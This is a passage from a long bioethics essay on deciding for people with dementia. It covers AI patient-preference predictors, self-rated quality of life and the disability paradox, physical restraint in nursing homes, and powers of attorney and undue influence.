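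That is true, but a man filling in a directive at least knows that doctors will act on it. If Tomas once emailed a friend, "Shoot me if I ever end up in a home," he was probably not giving instructions. Consenting to the use of his emails would deal with the privacy problem, but it wouldn't make the joke a considered wish.

### Predicting a choice without understanding it

Before the Swiss test appeared, Starke and his co-author Ralf Jox had criticised the personalised predictor, arguing that respecting a patient means understanding and applying his own reasoning, which requires knowing him for a long time. Earp and colleagues reply that if a grandfather wouldn't want treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, it helps to know this even if nobody knows why. They also point out that a language model can generate reasons, for example by citing a 1990 email in which the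 patient described a friend's father after a stroke and said he would never want to live like that.

A citation of that kind would be useful because Ingrid could read the email, but she could have relied on the email without any prediction. If there is no such email, the model has to use weaker clues, and its stated reason may not be what produced the answer. The model might be more useful for searching forty years of letters than for predicting a choice.

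Funer and Hempeler raise a different objection, which would apply even if the predictor had all the right reasons. Following Buchanan and Brock, they think that writing a directive is itself a choice, so a directive is more than evidence of what the patient would choose. A shop that can predict perfectly which coat a customer will buy still can't charge him for it before he buys it. Funer and Hempeler would prefer that developers use AI to help people write directives. In *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (2025), Earp and colleagues agreed that respecting autonomy takes more than satisfying preferences. They rank a real directive above any prediction, but note that decades of efforts to get people to write directives have had limited success.

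One suggestion, which would partly satisfy both sides, is for a predictor to draft a directive while Tomas is still well, so that he can correct and sign it. Whatever he signed would be his own decision, and the draft wouldn't have to be very accurate as long as he read it carefully.

### What it might do to families

Deciding for a relative can be very distressing. Howard and colleagues cite research in which a third of surrogates for intensive care patients developed symptoms associated with post-traumatic stress disorder, as did nearly 82% of those who made end-of-life decisions. A predictor might make Ingrid feel less alone with the choice, but it might also make things worse if she is sure her father would want the operation and it gives a 30% chance that he would. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* raises the concern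 that such a tool could make the decision harder for families, and that they might not feel free to reject its answer.

Earp and colleagues reply that families could choose not to use the predictor, and that families and doctors should remain responsible for the decision. They think disagreement with the predictor could even be useful, because it might lead a surrogate to notice that she is thinking about money or her own grief. They also mention grown children who have always deferred to an authoritarian parent and find it hard to take charge. Ingrid might be one of them, and might find it easier to refuse an operation if she believed the refusal came from her father.

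Whether the tool would be optional depends on who can opt out. Earp and colleagues would normally use it if the patient was known to want it. Of the 26 experienced surrogates whom Howard and colleagues interviewed, 21 supported the idea of a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate, but many thought that surrogates should decide how to use it, whatever the patient preferred. The sample is small, but the answers suggest a conflict over who decides, which better predictions wouldn't settle.

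### If the prediction were perfect

The other five surrogates said they wouldn't use a predictor because they had decided by the patient's best interests. Their objection was not about its accuracy. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates two parts of substituted judgment: the factual question of what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances if she had capacity, and the moral claim that surrogates ought to follow the answer. A predictor can help only with the factual question.

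Margo refused treatment in her imagined directive, and a perfect prediction of her choice would presumably have matched it. That prediction would not have settled the disagreement between Dworkin, who would have let her die, and Dresser, who would have given her the antibiotics.

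## Judging from outside how good a diminished life is

A surrogate who decides by best interests needs to know how good the patient's life is now, and she can't learn that by predicting what he would choose. Tomas sits by the window and sometimes can't find the word for a spoon. Ingrid thinks his life has become sad, but when she asks him, he says he's fine.

She could believe him, or she could conclude that he no longer grasps what he has lost. Researchers have often compared such answers with what other people expect, mostly for physical illness and disability. Many people with serious disabilities rate their lives well above what outsiders expect, a finding known as the disability paradox. In *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said they had a good or excellent quality of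 life, although most outsiders would have thought their daily lives undesirable.

Outsiders can greatly underestimate how disabled people rate their own lives. A fact sheet by Gill (1999), *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, cites a survey in which 86% of people with high-level quadriplegia rated their quality of life as average or better. Only 17% of emergency doctors, nurses and technicians thought they would do so if they became quadriplegic themselves. The sheet was compiled by Not Dead Yet, a group that campaigns against assisted suicide and probably didn't look for less favorable results. In the Irish survey *Self-rated health and quality of life in adults attending regional disability services*, 180 adults with physical or sensory disabilities rated their quality of life significantly lower than the general population did, though such ratings could still be much higher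 than outsiders would expect. The 247 adults with intellectual disabilities rated theirs higher than the general population did.

### Moods on dialysis

A patient who rates his life as good may be exaggerating, perhaps because he doesn't want his carers to think he complains, or because he remembers his best hours better than his dull ones. Outsiders could then be right about how he feels from hour to hour. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues tested this in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005) by asking people about their mood at random moments for a week.

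The study matched 49 patients with kidney failure, who needed a machine to filter their blood for about three hours three times a week, with 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. Everyone carried a palmtop computer that beeped at random every couple of hours, and rated their mood just before each beep from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Each person answered about forty times on average. Afterwards, they estimated what their mood had been over the week and what it would be in other circumstances.

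| Average mood | Patients | Healthy people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Remembered afterwards | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagined for a described life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined for a life without kidney disease | 1.16 | Not asked |

The dialysis patients hadn't exaggerated, but the healthy people misremembered their week as worse than it was. The healthy people also expected dialysis to make their mood unpleasant on average, although the patients' mood was clearly pleasant.

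The measured difference between the groups, 0.13, wasn't statistically significant. This doesn't show that the groups were equally happy, because the sample was only large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.23. But any real difference is probably much smaller than the healthy people imagined.

Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, and the most miserable might have refused. Riis and colleagues therefore gave most of those who declined a short questionnaire about their typical mood, and 79% of those who received it filled it in. Their average was 0.74, almost the same as the participants'. This is a better check than most such surveys have. However, the researchers excluded patients with dementia, so nobody like Tomas took part.

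### Locked-in syndrome

Dialysis patients can still work, travel and talk to their friends. People with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious but can't speak or move their limbs, usually because of a stroke in the brainstem. In the classic form, they communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association and asked them to rate their present well-being on a scale from +5, the best period of their life before the syndrome, to −5, their worst period ever.

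Of the 65 people whose answers were complete enough to analyse, 47 (72%) rated themselves at zero or above, which the researchers counted as happy. Their median rating was +3. The other 18 (28%) were unhappy, with a median of −4.

The 72% depends heavily on who answered. Of the 168 people invited, 77 never replied, and 26 of the 91 who did left essential questions unanswered. The 72% is 47 of the remaining 65. Among everyone invited, the share who were happy could be anywhere from 28%, if everyone missing was unhappy, to 89%, if everyone missing was happy. Neither extreme is likely, but Bruno and colleagues acknowledge that those who didn't reply may have had the worst lives. The 26 people with incomplete answers also reported more pain than the 65.

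The respondents needed a carer's help to answer. Helpers were told in writing not to influence them, but a man whose wife is writing down his blinks may still not want to tell her that he is wretched. About half of the 65 had also recovered some speech and 70% some movement in their limbs, so many were less paralysed than the name of the condition suggests. The answers could also be biased the other way if the patients remembered life before the stroke as better than it was, since their present lives would then look worse by comparison.

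People who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier. They may have adapted, but the unhappy ones may also have died sooner. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a later survey with the same problem. Nearly 75% of 39 patients reported a stable or improved quality of life after six years, but anyone who died in between couldn't answer the second time.

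The French survey shows that some locked-in people are happy, which many healthy people would have thought impossible. We can't use it to estimate what share are happy.

### Two ratings of one life with dementia

People with mild to moderate dementia can rate their own quality of life fairly reliably. In *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives*, Engel, Sokolova and colleagues (2024) pooled 96 studies in which a person with dementia and a carer answered the same questionnaire about that person's life. The carers usually gave the lower rating. In *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer's Disease (QoL-AD)*, for instance, 1,330 people with dementia rated their own lives at an average of 33.2 points, while their carers rated those lives at 29.8.

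It matters how researchers put the question to the carer. When they asked for the carer's own view, the gap was 0.53 standard deviations, and when they asked the carer to answer as the person would, it was 0.25. One study in the review asked both ways. The people with dementia averaged 34.7, their carers expected them to answer 32.1, and the carers' own view was 29.5. So about half of this gap wasn't ignorance of what the person would say. Ingrid may know perfectly well that Tomas would call his life good, and think he is wrong. (On one questionnaire, the DEMQOL, carers answering as the person would were slightly more cheerful than the person.)

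Ingrid also couldn't correct her rating by adding a few points. Besides rating lives a little too low overall, carers often disagreed with the people they cared for about whose life was going well. Six studies measured agreement between the two on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.5 is poor, and the pooled result was 0.3.

The gap is larger when dementia is more severe. When carers gave their own view, it rose from 0.39 standard deviations in mild dementia to 0.74 in moderate and 1.28 in severe, although only four comparisons covered severe cases. In *Generic quality of life assessment in dementia patients*, Schiffczyk, Romero and colleagues (2010) followed 137 patients and found that the patients' ratings of their own lives were unrelated to severity. If that holds generally, the gap widens because carers' ratings fall.

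The evidence is mixed on whether ratings depend on who the carer is. In the pooled studies, relatives giving their own view were somewhat further from the patient's rating than staff were. Engel and colleagues suggest that relatives compare the person with how he used to be, while staff compare him with other residents. Sakka, Igarashi and colleagues (2020), in *Agreement Between Proxy-Rated and Self-Reported Quality of Life for Persons With Dementia*, also found that home-care nurses' ratings were closer to patients' own than relatives' ratings were. But Robertson, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy rated quality of life of care home residents with dementia*, found no overall difference between staff and family ratings.

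Carers also give lower ratings when the patient's difficult behaviour distresses them, according to *Quality of life and factors affecting it in patients with Alzheimer's disease*. After a fourth night without sleep, Ingrid may be rating her own life as well as her father's. But the study's statistical models explained only 12% and 26% of the variation in the gap.

### Why outsiders expect worse

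When Ingrid tries to imagine being Tomas, she may think only about what he has lost, such as his driving licence and his long arguments about ships, and forget that he spends most of the day on things that haven't changed much, like toast and the radio. Psychologists call this a focusing illusion. She may also underestimate how much he has adapted, by imagining his first bad week of confusion and assuming that the third year feels the same.

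But Ingrid may not have made a mistake. Tomas may have changed how he uses the scale, so that "good" now means good for a man of his age with dementia. They could then agree about how he feels and still give different ratings.

People do sometimes change their standards like this. Older adults rate their own health higher when the top of the scale is perfect health for someone their age than when it is perfect health for a twenty-year-old. *Are They Really That Happy?*, by Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, reports this result and tests whether changed standards explain the disability paradox.

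They asked 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither to rate life with 25 conditions from 0 to 100. The list included dandruff, paraplegia, a boss you hate, and both diseases. If sick people simply give higher numbers, then lung patients should rate dandruff and paraplegia higher too, and lung disease should keep its place in the order. It didn't. Each group of patients ranked its own disease higher than healthy people did, but rated the other group's disease and the rest of the list about the same. (Caring for an elderly parent averaged 56.7, roughly level with infertility and with being thirty pounds overweight.)

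This is good evidence against a general change in how patients use numbers, but it doesn't rule out that people like to think well of whatever condition they have. The difference in ratings for lung disease was also only just significant.

Lung patients rated their own lives at 73.0, compared with 82.7 for people without either disease. But the people without either disease rated life with the lung condition at 54.4, so they expected a loss of about 28 points when the actual difference was about 10.

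There is also direct evidence on the other two explanations. *Cognitive determinants of affective forecasting errors* describes an experiment in which people who first estimated how much time they would spend on ordinary daily activities made less extreme predictions about how a future event would make them feel. We would expect this from the focusing illusion. For illness, though, Riis and colleagues cite two studies that make this explanation less plausible.

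Following the same people over time helps to measure adaptation. *Does Happiness Adapt?* (Oswald and Powdthavee, 2007) followed people who became disabled and estimated that they adapted by about 30% to 50%, depending on how severe the disability was. That is far from complete, and less than the dialysis patients' moods suggest. *Happily Hopeless*, by Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, followed people with a colostomy, an opening through which the bowel empties into a bag, for six months. People whose colostomy was permanent adapted, while those who could hope to have it reversed did not. So a daughter who keeps telling her father that he will soon be back to normal may be making things harder for him.

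Underestimated adaptation is the best-supported explanation, though it may not be the only one. A review, *Misimagining the Unimaginable*, concluded that patients misreport their well-being and healthy people also mispredict it. Even the dialysis result has a second possible explanation. The patients thought they would have averaged 1.16 without kidney disease, well above what healthy people reported. Riis and colleagues conclude that the patients didn't realise how far they had adapted. But the patients may instead have come to call a merely tolerable afternoon "pleasant", in which case they could have been right that good health would feel much better. Riis and colleagues think this unlikely but can't exclude it.

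Someone with severe dementia couldn't rank 25 conditions, so it is harder to rule out that Tomas's standards have changed. He may also not notice some of what he has lost, which is a reason to distrust him if he says he can still drive. It is a much weaker reason to distrust him when he says he is enjoying the morning, because a loss he doesn't notice can't be spoiling it.

### When someone has stopped wanting more

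Even if Tomas really is content, his contentment may have a bad cause. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's preference is adaptive, meaning it formed by adjusting to restricted options. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people deprived for a long time may train themselves to want little, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to how well they are doing. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum similarly argued that everyone is entitled to certain real opportunities, such as being able to move about freely, whether or not they feel the lack of them.

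Suppose Tomas's nursing home is short of staff and takes residents out once a month. He asks for a walk every day for a year, then stops asking. Now he says he isn't bothered about going out, and it would be convenient for the home to believe him.

But successful adaptation to disability looks much the same. Bruno and colleagues suggest that the happy locked-in patients may have managed to reorder their needs and values, while the unhappy ones couldn't let go of the values of their earlier lives. If we distrusted every preference formed this way, we would have to disregard the testimony of the people who know most about the condition.

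The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to treating disabled people's preferences like this, in work including *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009). To dismiss a wheelchair user's satisfaction as adaptive, we would already have to believe that her life is worse because she can't walk, which is the very thing we were trying to find out. Barnes defends a "mere-difference" view, on which being physically disabled doesn't by itself make someone worse off. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, she accuses the two critics of not appreciating the special problems of evidence in debates about disability.

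She is right that it would be circular to assume the disability is bad and then use that to discredit anyone who disagrees. Her argument is harder to apply to Tomas, because dementia damages some of the abilities he would need to judge his own life. But Ingrid can be suspicious about the walks without a theory of disability, because she knows he used to ask for them every day. She can take him out on Tuesday and see whether he enjoys it.

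The philosopher Jessica Begon thinks this dispute conflates two reasons for setting a preference aside. The preference may be a bad guide to what is good for the person, or only a bad guide to what others owe him. In *Disability, rationality, and justice*, she counts a preference as irrational only if it is a bad guide to well-being. Tomas might be sensible to stop longing for walks he couldn't have, and happier for it, but the home would still owe him the walks.

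### What Ingrid can learn from "I'm fine"

If Tomas says he is fine, eats well and hums along to the radio, that is strong evidence that he isn't suffering in the way Ingrid feared. It should count for more than her impression, since outsiders often underestimate how good such a life is. As Dresser would point out, it also weakens any earlier refusal of treatment he made because he expected to be miserable, though not one based on his idea of dignity.

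Happy patients don't always want doctors to prolong their lives, either. Only half of the happy locked-in patients wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped, compared with 14% of the unhappy ones. Just four of the 59 people who answered a question about euthanasia wanted it, although it was illegal in France and some may have been reluctant to say so. These patients could still think clearly about death and spell out an answer. Tomas can tell Ingrid that he likes his mornings, but he may no longer be able to tell her whether he would go through an operation to have more of them.

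## Physical restraint in nursing homes and the right to take risks

Suppose Tomas enjoys his mornings and keeps getting up to look out of the other window, but he sometimes falls. His nursing home could fasten a belt across his lap to keep him seated. He would probably hate it, even if the staff sincerely believed it was for his own good.

Dignity of risk is the claim that respect for a dependent person includes letting them take ordinary risks. The idea comes from Robert Perske's *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (1972), an article about people much younger than most nursing home residents. Perske ran an association for children with intellectual disabilities in Omaha and had travelled to Sweden and Denmark to see how people with these disabilities lived. In Stockholm, members of a youth club had to find their own way to a clubroom in the city centre. Sometimes the leaders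 took them to a district they had never seen and left them to get home by asking strangers. In factories, Perske watched people with intellectual disabilities operate punch presses that could have crushed their hands.

Perske thought that overprotection stops people from developing, damages their sense of dignity and lowers them in the eyes of others. He described a ten-year-old who wandered away from an institution into freezing woods. Two teenage residents asked to join the search, waited while a staff member got permission, and then found him. The staff became more aware only afterwards that 75 other teenagers there might have helped too.

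On this view, people lose something even when protection keeps them from getting hurt. Perske wrote that "there can be a dehumanizing indignity in safety". But he asked only for a "fair and prudent" share of risk, matched to what each person could do. He gave no injury figures, so we can't tell from his article how often people were hurt under the Scandinavian approach.

Part of the argument is weaker for Tomas, who won't grow more independent with practice, but the part about dignity doesn't depend on his age. *Dignity of risk* (2011), a post on a health care ethics blog, applies Perske's idea to a frail old woman who loves her apartment but may fall there. Her family and doctors have to ask how much risk is acceptable rather than how to remove it.

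### How restraint became routine

By the late 1980s, American nursing homes were restraining an estimated half of their residents in some form, according to *Untie the Elderly* (1990), the Senate Special Committee on Aging's record of a December 1989 symposium. Jill Blakeslee, a nurse at the Kendal Corporation, whose homes had managed without restraints for sixteen years, showed slides of lap belts, vests with straps that staff knotted behind the chair, and chairs with a tray across the front to stop people getting up. Nursing homes usually used these restraints to prevent falls or wandering.

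Senator John Heinz described Mr H, an 83-year-old who was recovering from a broken hip and kept trying to walk the short distance from his wheelchair to the bathroom. He fell, tried again the next day, fell again and cut his head. The nursing home belted him into a chair, where he begged passers-by to untie him.

Short staffing probably made restraint more common. *Facility and area variation affecting the use of physical restraints* found, in 1990 data on 2,000 residents, that homes with few nurses were more likely to restrain people, even after controlling for residents' level of disability.

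Blakeslee argued that belts save no labour if staff follow the rules, which required them to release a restrained resident every two hours by day and every four at night. Blakeslee allowed twenty minutes for each release, including a trip to the toilet and skin care, so ten releases took three hours and twenty minutes. Meals, washing and dressing brought the total to more than four and a half hours a day, whereas the required minimum was about two and a half hours of care per resident. Some of that time isn't due to the belt, since unrestrained residents also need the toilet. But her figures suggest that many homes were leaving people tied up for longer than the rules allowed.

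### What the 1987 law required

Congress passed a nursing home reform law in 1987 that took effect in 1990. Under the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* (2011), residents have a right to be free from physical or chemical restraints "imposed for purposes of discipline or convenience" and not required to treat their medical symptoms. A home may restrain someone only to keep that person or other residents safe. Except in emergencies, it also needs a doctor's written order stating how long and in what circumstances the restraint may be used. The federal regulation, quoted in LTCCC's *Physical Restraints Fact Sheet* (2019), includes the same right.

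This does not ban restraint, so Mr H's home could still have argued that he needed the belt for his safety, and a doctor might have agreed.

AHRQ's *Percent of long-stay nursing home residents who were physically restrained*, a federal table, records a fall from 9.7% in 2002 to 5.9% in 2006. The 2006 figure was 13.4% in California and 2.1% in Delaware, and it is hard to believe that residents' needs differed enough to explain a sixfold gap. These figures are twenty years old, so they don't show how common restraint is now.

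The comparison with 1989 isn't quite fair either, because the earlier estimate covered restraint in any form. Datalign's *Percent of Residents Who Were Physically Restrained (Long Stay)* describes the official measure as covering only daily use of trunk restraints, limb restraints and chairs that prevent rising. The measure leaves out bed rails, so a woman who spends every night behind rails she can't lower would count as unrestrained.

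Differences in counting probably don't explain most of a fall from half to a tenth. But the law came at the same time as a national campaign against restraints and some expensive lawsuits over their misuse. Without a comparison group of homes the law didn't cover, nobody can say how much of the fall it caused.

### Whether restraints prevent injuries

Mary Tinetti and colleagues (1992) followed 397 residents of twelve Connecticut nursing homes for a year. All could move about, and none was restrained at the start. During the year, staff restrained 122 of them at least some of the time. Of these, 17% were seriously injured in a fall, compared with 5% of those never restrained. After adjustment for other risk factors, the odds of a serious injury were about ten times as high for restrained residents (confidence interval roughly 3 to 37).

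This doesn't show that belts cause injuries. Staff chose whom to restrain, presumably the people they most expected to get hurt, and adjustment removes only the differences that the researchers measured. The study does show that many restrained people still get badly hurt, so a belt is a poor guarantee of safety. The American Medical Association's *Report of the Council on Scientific Affairs* (Altman and Karlan, 1999) concluded that restraint adds more risk of falls and other bad outcomes than it prevents. That may well be true, but it is a stronger claim than studies like Tinetti's can support.

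Trials avoid the problem of staff choosing whom to restrain, because researchers decide which homes get help to use fewer restraints. In 1997 Lois Evans, a nursing researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, and her colleagues reported a trial in three nursing homes. One home carried on as usual. Staff at another had ten training sessions over six months, and staff at the third had the same training plus a specialist's advice about the residents they found hardest to manage. Restraint fell most in the home that got both. But each group had only one home, so a new manager in one of them could have produced the same result. *A cluster randomized trial of an educational intervention* later tested a similar combination with residents who had dementia or psychiatric illness and found no effect on restraint.

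The best evidence is Cochrane's *Interventions for preventing and reducing the use of physical restraints*, a 2023 review of eleven studies, ten of them randomised, with 19,003 participants in total. Training alone gave inconsistent results. Programmes that also changed a home's policies and trained some staff to support the others probably reduced the number of residents in restraints by about 14%. They cut the number restrained with belts by nearly half. Newswise's *Supportive managers reduce care home restraint use* reports an overall fall from 274 restrained residents per thousand to 236.

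We can treat that reduction as causal. The review also found little or no effect on falls and fall injuries, which is reassuring but less certain because so few people were released from restraints. If a belt prevented a serious injury for one in ten of the people wearing it, releasing 38 people in every thousand would lead to about four more serious injuries per thousand residents, and trials of this size could easily miss that increase.

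One study in the review found little or no difference in quality of life, which may disappoint advocates of the dignity of risk. But that result is an average over everyone in the homes, most of whom weren't in restraints to begin with.

### What replaced the belts

A home can replace a resident's restraint belt with a drug that makes her too drowsy to stand. The 1987 law covers drugs used this way, but they are harder to recognise as restraints because a doctor can prescribe the same drug for a medical reason.

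In 2002 the government began publishing restraint rates for individual nursing homes, but exempted small ones. *The Effects of Public Reporting on Physical Restraints and Antipsychotic Use* (Konetzka, Brauner and colleagues, 2014) compared residents with severe cognitive impairment in exempt and non-exempt homes. McKnight's, a news outlet for the care industry, reported that restraint fell faster in the non-exempt homes. Those homes also prescribed more antipsychotics over the next three years, while the exempt homes had no comparable rise. The paper concluded that about 36% of the increase in antipsychotic use between 2002 and early 2005 could plausibly be due to the published restraint rates. Comparing the two groups gives better evidence of cause than a before-and-after comparison, although small homes may differ from large ones in other ways.

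The government now tracks antipsychotics too. CMS's *National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care in Nursing Homes* reports that the share of long-stay residents taking them fell from 23.9% in late 2011 to 14.2% in the second quarter of 2025. The count excludes anyone diagnosed with schizophrenia, Huntington's disease or Tourette's syndrome. LTCCC, an advocacy group, is concerned that too many homes falsely diagnose elderly residents with schizophrenia to keep them out of the figures, which would make the reported decline larger than the real one.

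Reducing physical restraint doesn't always lead homes to use more drugs instead. In the Cochrane trials, the programmes that reduced restraint probably made little or no difference to prescriptions of drugs that affect mood and behaviour. Perhaps staff in those trials learned other ways to look after people, whereas a home worried about its published restraint rate only had to lower that rate.

There is much less evidence about alarms, cameras and locked doors. None of them is on the official list of restraints, though a locked ward can confine thirty people at once. A man with a chair alarm may walk no more than he did in a belt if an aide tells him to sit down every time he shifts his weight. *Physical Restraint Use in Nursing Homes*, a review of studies from different regions, includes one study that found no significant relationship between surveillance technology and restraint. Nobody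 seems to have good figures on how often homes replaced belts with locked doors.

### A woman who wants to walk alone

Vera is 87 and has moderate dementia. She falls about twice a month and broke her wrist in the spring. Every afternoon she wants to walk down the corridor to the piano, and she gets angry when anyone takes her arm. Her nursing home has several options.

| What the home does | Risk to Vera | Risk or cost to others |
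| --- | --- | --- |
| Belts her into a chair | Weaker legs, pressure sores, incontinence, fear and anger; strangulation if staff fit the device badly | The home can be sued if staff misuse the belt |
| Gives her an antipsychotic | Dangerous side effects, and she may be too drowsy for the piano | Very little |
| Puts an alarm on her chair | She may fall before anyone comes, or staff may stop her every time | Staff have to break off from helping someone else |
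| Sends an aide with her | Fewer falls, perhaps, but she isn't walking alone | Other residents wait, and the aide may get hurt trying to catch her |
| Makes the route safer and lets her go | She may break a hip | The aide and the home may get the blame, and her family may feel guilty |

The last option looks best to me, if the home does the first half of it properly. It could improve the lighting, lower her bed, check her glasses and put chairs along the corridor so she can rest. An aide could stay within sight without touching her.

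The evidence for a belt is poor, even though Vera's frequent falls seem like the best argument for using one. In Tinetti's study, 92 people fell more than twice. Among them, 20% of those whom staff restrained were seriously injured, compared with 16% of the others. The difference is too small to show that a belt would harm Vera, but the results give no reason to think that it would protect her.

### Fear of blame

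If Vera falls and breaks her hip, somebody has to write a report with the time, the place and the name of whoever was on duty. If she loses the use of her legs over a winter belted into her chair, there is no single incident to report, and her family may put the loss down to her age. Because the aide and the home share the blame for a fall, while Vera bears most of the harm from the belt, an aide who wants to avoid blame has a reason to use the belt even when it is worse for her.

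At the 1989 symposium, David Mettler, the risk manager of a company with about 345 nursing homes, said that its homes had been sued for failing to restrain residents, sometimes successfully. He added that even a case the home wins costs money and damages its reputation. But Alan Hunt, a lawyer who had reviewed the published cases, found that using restraints had led to more successful lawsuits than not using them. In an Alabama case, a court awarded $2.5 million after an 86-year-old woman strangled in a restraint vest of the wrong size.

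Hunt was also chairman of Kendal's board, so he had an interest in this conclusion. A lawyer in the audience objected that published cases leave out most of the complaints that families make. Hunt agreed that he was relying mainly on appeal decisions and that many cases never get that far. He thought lawsuits over failure to restrain were scarce because the death of a frail old person brings little in damages, which gives lawyers little incentive to sue.

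Marshall Kapp, a lawyer who taught at a medical school, thought that providers' beliefs about the law affected them more than the law itself. When he presented a poster on managing legal risk in nursing homes, four people separately asked whether he meant tying residents down so that they wouldn't fall and sue. He proposed that states let residents, or their surrogates, formally accept the risk of going without restraints, which would relieve the home of liability for it. This seems sensible as long as the home remains liable for wet floors and missing staff. Otherwise, homes could get a signature instead of looking after the resident.

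### A risk she can't understand

Vera may not be choosing to take a risk, although the argument so far assumes she is. A man of eighty who climbs a ladder knows he could fall, but Vera may have forgotten about her wrist and may think her legs work as they did when she was fifty. English law protects unwise decisions only if the person has the capacity to make them. If she can't grasp the danger, it is misleading to say the home respects her choice to face it, and a lazy home could use her dignity as an excuse for leaving her on the floor.

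The objection is right that Vera can't make this choice herself, but that doesn't support using the belt. She doesn't understand the pressure sores and wasted muscles that restraint can cause any better than she understands broken hips. Somebody else has to choose between these dangers for her, and her lack of capacity doesn't make the belt the default. She does know she wants to walk to the piano. If she spends the afternoon pulling at the strap, that is good evidence of how she feels, and whoever decides for her should consider it along with how she lived before.

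Her lack of understanding does mean that others should accept less risk for her. A capable woman may cross a busy road without looking, but Vera's son shouldn't agree to let her do the same. Perske's requirement that risks match a person's abilities already allows for this.

Joanne Lynn, a doctor at the symposium, asked whether tying someone up is an affront to a basic liberty or one more element of a treatment plan. If it is part of a treatment plan, someone should weigh its benefits and harms in each case, and some people will be restrained. But people should not be restrained if it violates a basic liberty, even when they would be better off tied up. Kapp took a position in between, favoring a presumption against restraint, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to use it.

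That presumption would probably free Vera, but it won't settle every case. Joanne Rader, a nurse who helped homes reduce restraint, estimated that nobody could work out how to do without it for 5% or 10% of residents. One of her examples was a patient who can't swallow after a stroke and keeps pulling out the feeding tube. Without the tube he may die, and nobody knows yet whether he will recover. Tying his hand for two weeks while the doctors find out is much easier to defend than tying it for the rest of his life.

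## Financial abuse by those who manage an older person's affairs

A visitor can see a belt across Tomas's lap but would not notice if Ingrid were emptying his bank account, and Tomas might not notice either.

She could have gained access to the account properly. While he was well, Tomas could have signed a power of attorney, a document in which one person, the principal, authorises another, the agent, to handle his money and property. This authority used to end when the principal lost capacity, which is when he was likely to need it. According to *The Durable Power of Attorney*, a legal article, in 1954 Virginia passed the first statute to change this. Lawyers call a power of attorney durable if it continues after that point.

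American states make their own rules on powers of attorney, but they can copy the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model drafted by NCCUSL, a national body of state-appointed lawyers. Under the model, Tomas only has to sign the document, though banks may be reluctant to accept it if no notary has confirmed his signature. It takes effect at once and is durable unless he specifies otherwise. It doesn't lapse over time, so a document he signed at seventy is still valid at ninety.

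While Tomas has mental capacity, he can read his bank statements, ask Ingrid about a withdrawal and revoke her authority if he doesn't like her answer. Once he has dementia, she has the same powers over his money, but Tomas, who has the most reason to check on her, can't follow a bank statement.

Some people try to protect themselves by having a power of attorney start only when they lose capacity. In a 2002 survey cited by NCCUSL, 23% of lawyers said their clients preferred this. It keeps Ingrid out of the account while Tomas can manage it himself, but he never sees how she handles his money. If the power starts at once, he can watch her use it for a few years and change his mind.

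### What the agent owes

An agent is a fiduciary, someone who must act in another person's interests. Under the model act, Ingrid has some duties that the document can't remove. She must follow Tomas's reasonable expectations as far as she knows them, and otherwise act in his best interest. She must also act in good faith and stay within the authority he gave her.

Other duties apply unless Tomas changes them. Ingrid has to be loyal to him, avoid conflicts of interest that would stop her from judging impartially, and take the care that agents ordinarily take. She must record everything she receives and spends for him. She should also cooperate with whoever makes his medical decisions and try to preserve his plans for his estate, if consistent with his best interest.

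The model act's duty of loyalty allows an agent to benefit from what she does for the principal if she acts with care and in his best interest. On those terms, Ingrid could use his money to build a downstairs bathroom in her house so that he can live with her, even though she will still have the bathroom after he dies. The traditional rule required an agent to act solely for the principal's benefit. NCCUSL's reason for allowing such benefits is that most agents are relatives, who often own property jointly with the principal or expect to inherit from him.

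That is realistic, but record-keeping won't remove one temptation. If Ingrid is her father's heir, any money she doesn't spend on him may later come to her. She could keep perfect accounts and still profit by buying him cheaper shoes and fewer hours of nursing.

If Ingrid breaks her duties, she has to restore what Tomas lost. But someone has to discover the breach first, and she needn't show her records unless a court orders it or an entitled person asks, such as Tomas, his guardian or a public agency responsible for protecting him. Her brother can't demand the records, though he can ask a court to review her conduct.

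The court must dismiss the brother's request if Tomas asks it to, unless Tomas lacks the capacity to revoke the power. This protects a man with capacity from an interfering son, but it works less well if he depends on Ingrid for everything and does whatever she suggests.

### Undue influence

Undue influence means using a position of trust or power to replace another person's will with one's own. Ordinary affection doesn't count. According to a review of cases by the law firm Farrell Fritz, a will fails on this ground in New York only if there was coercion, and family ties or the memory of kind acts aren't enough. So a man may leave a woman his house because she nursed him. In one case in the review, the court rejected a claim against a man's long-term girlfriend after his financial adviser testified that she was reluctant to influence his investments or hold his power of attorney.

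A carer can coerce an older person without threatening him, by controlling whom he talks to and what he hears. A widower, for example, might come to depend on one carer for meals, lifts and medicines. She answers the phone and tells his friends that he is too tired to see them, until they stop ringing. She is now his main source of news about his own family, so when she tells him that his son only wants the house, nobody is there to contradict her. A few months later she suggests a new will and drives him to a lawyer she has chosen. He may sign it willingly, because it is sensible given the facts as he knows them.

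These steps are hard to recognise on their own because honest carers do most of the same things. Ingrid, for example, also answers the phone, and sometimes Tomas really is too tired.

### Brooke Astor and her son

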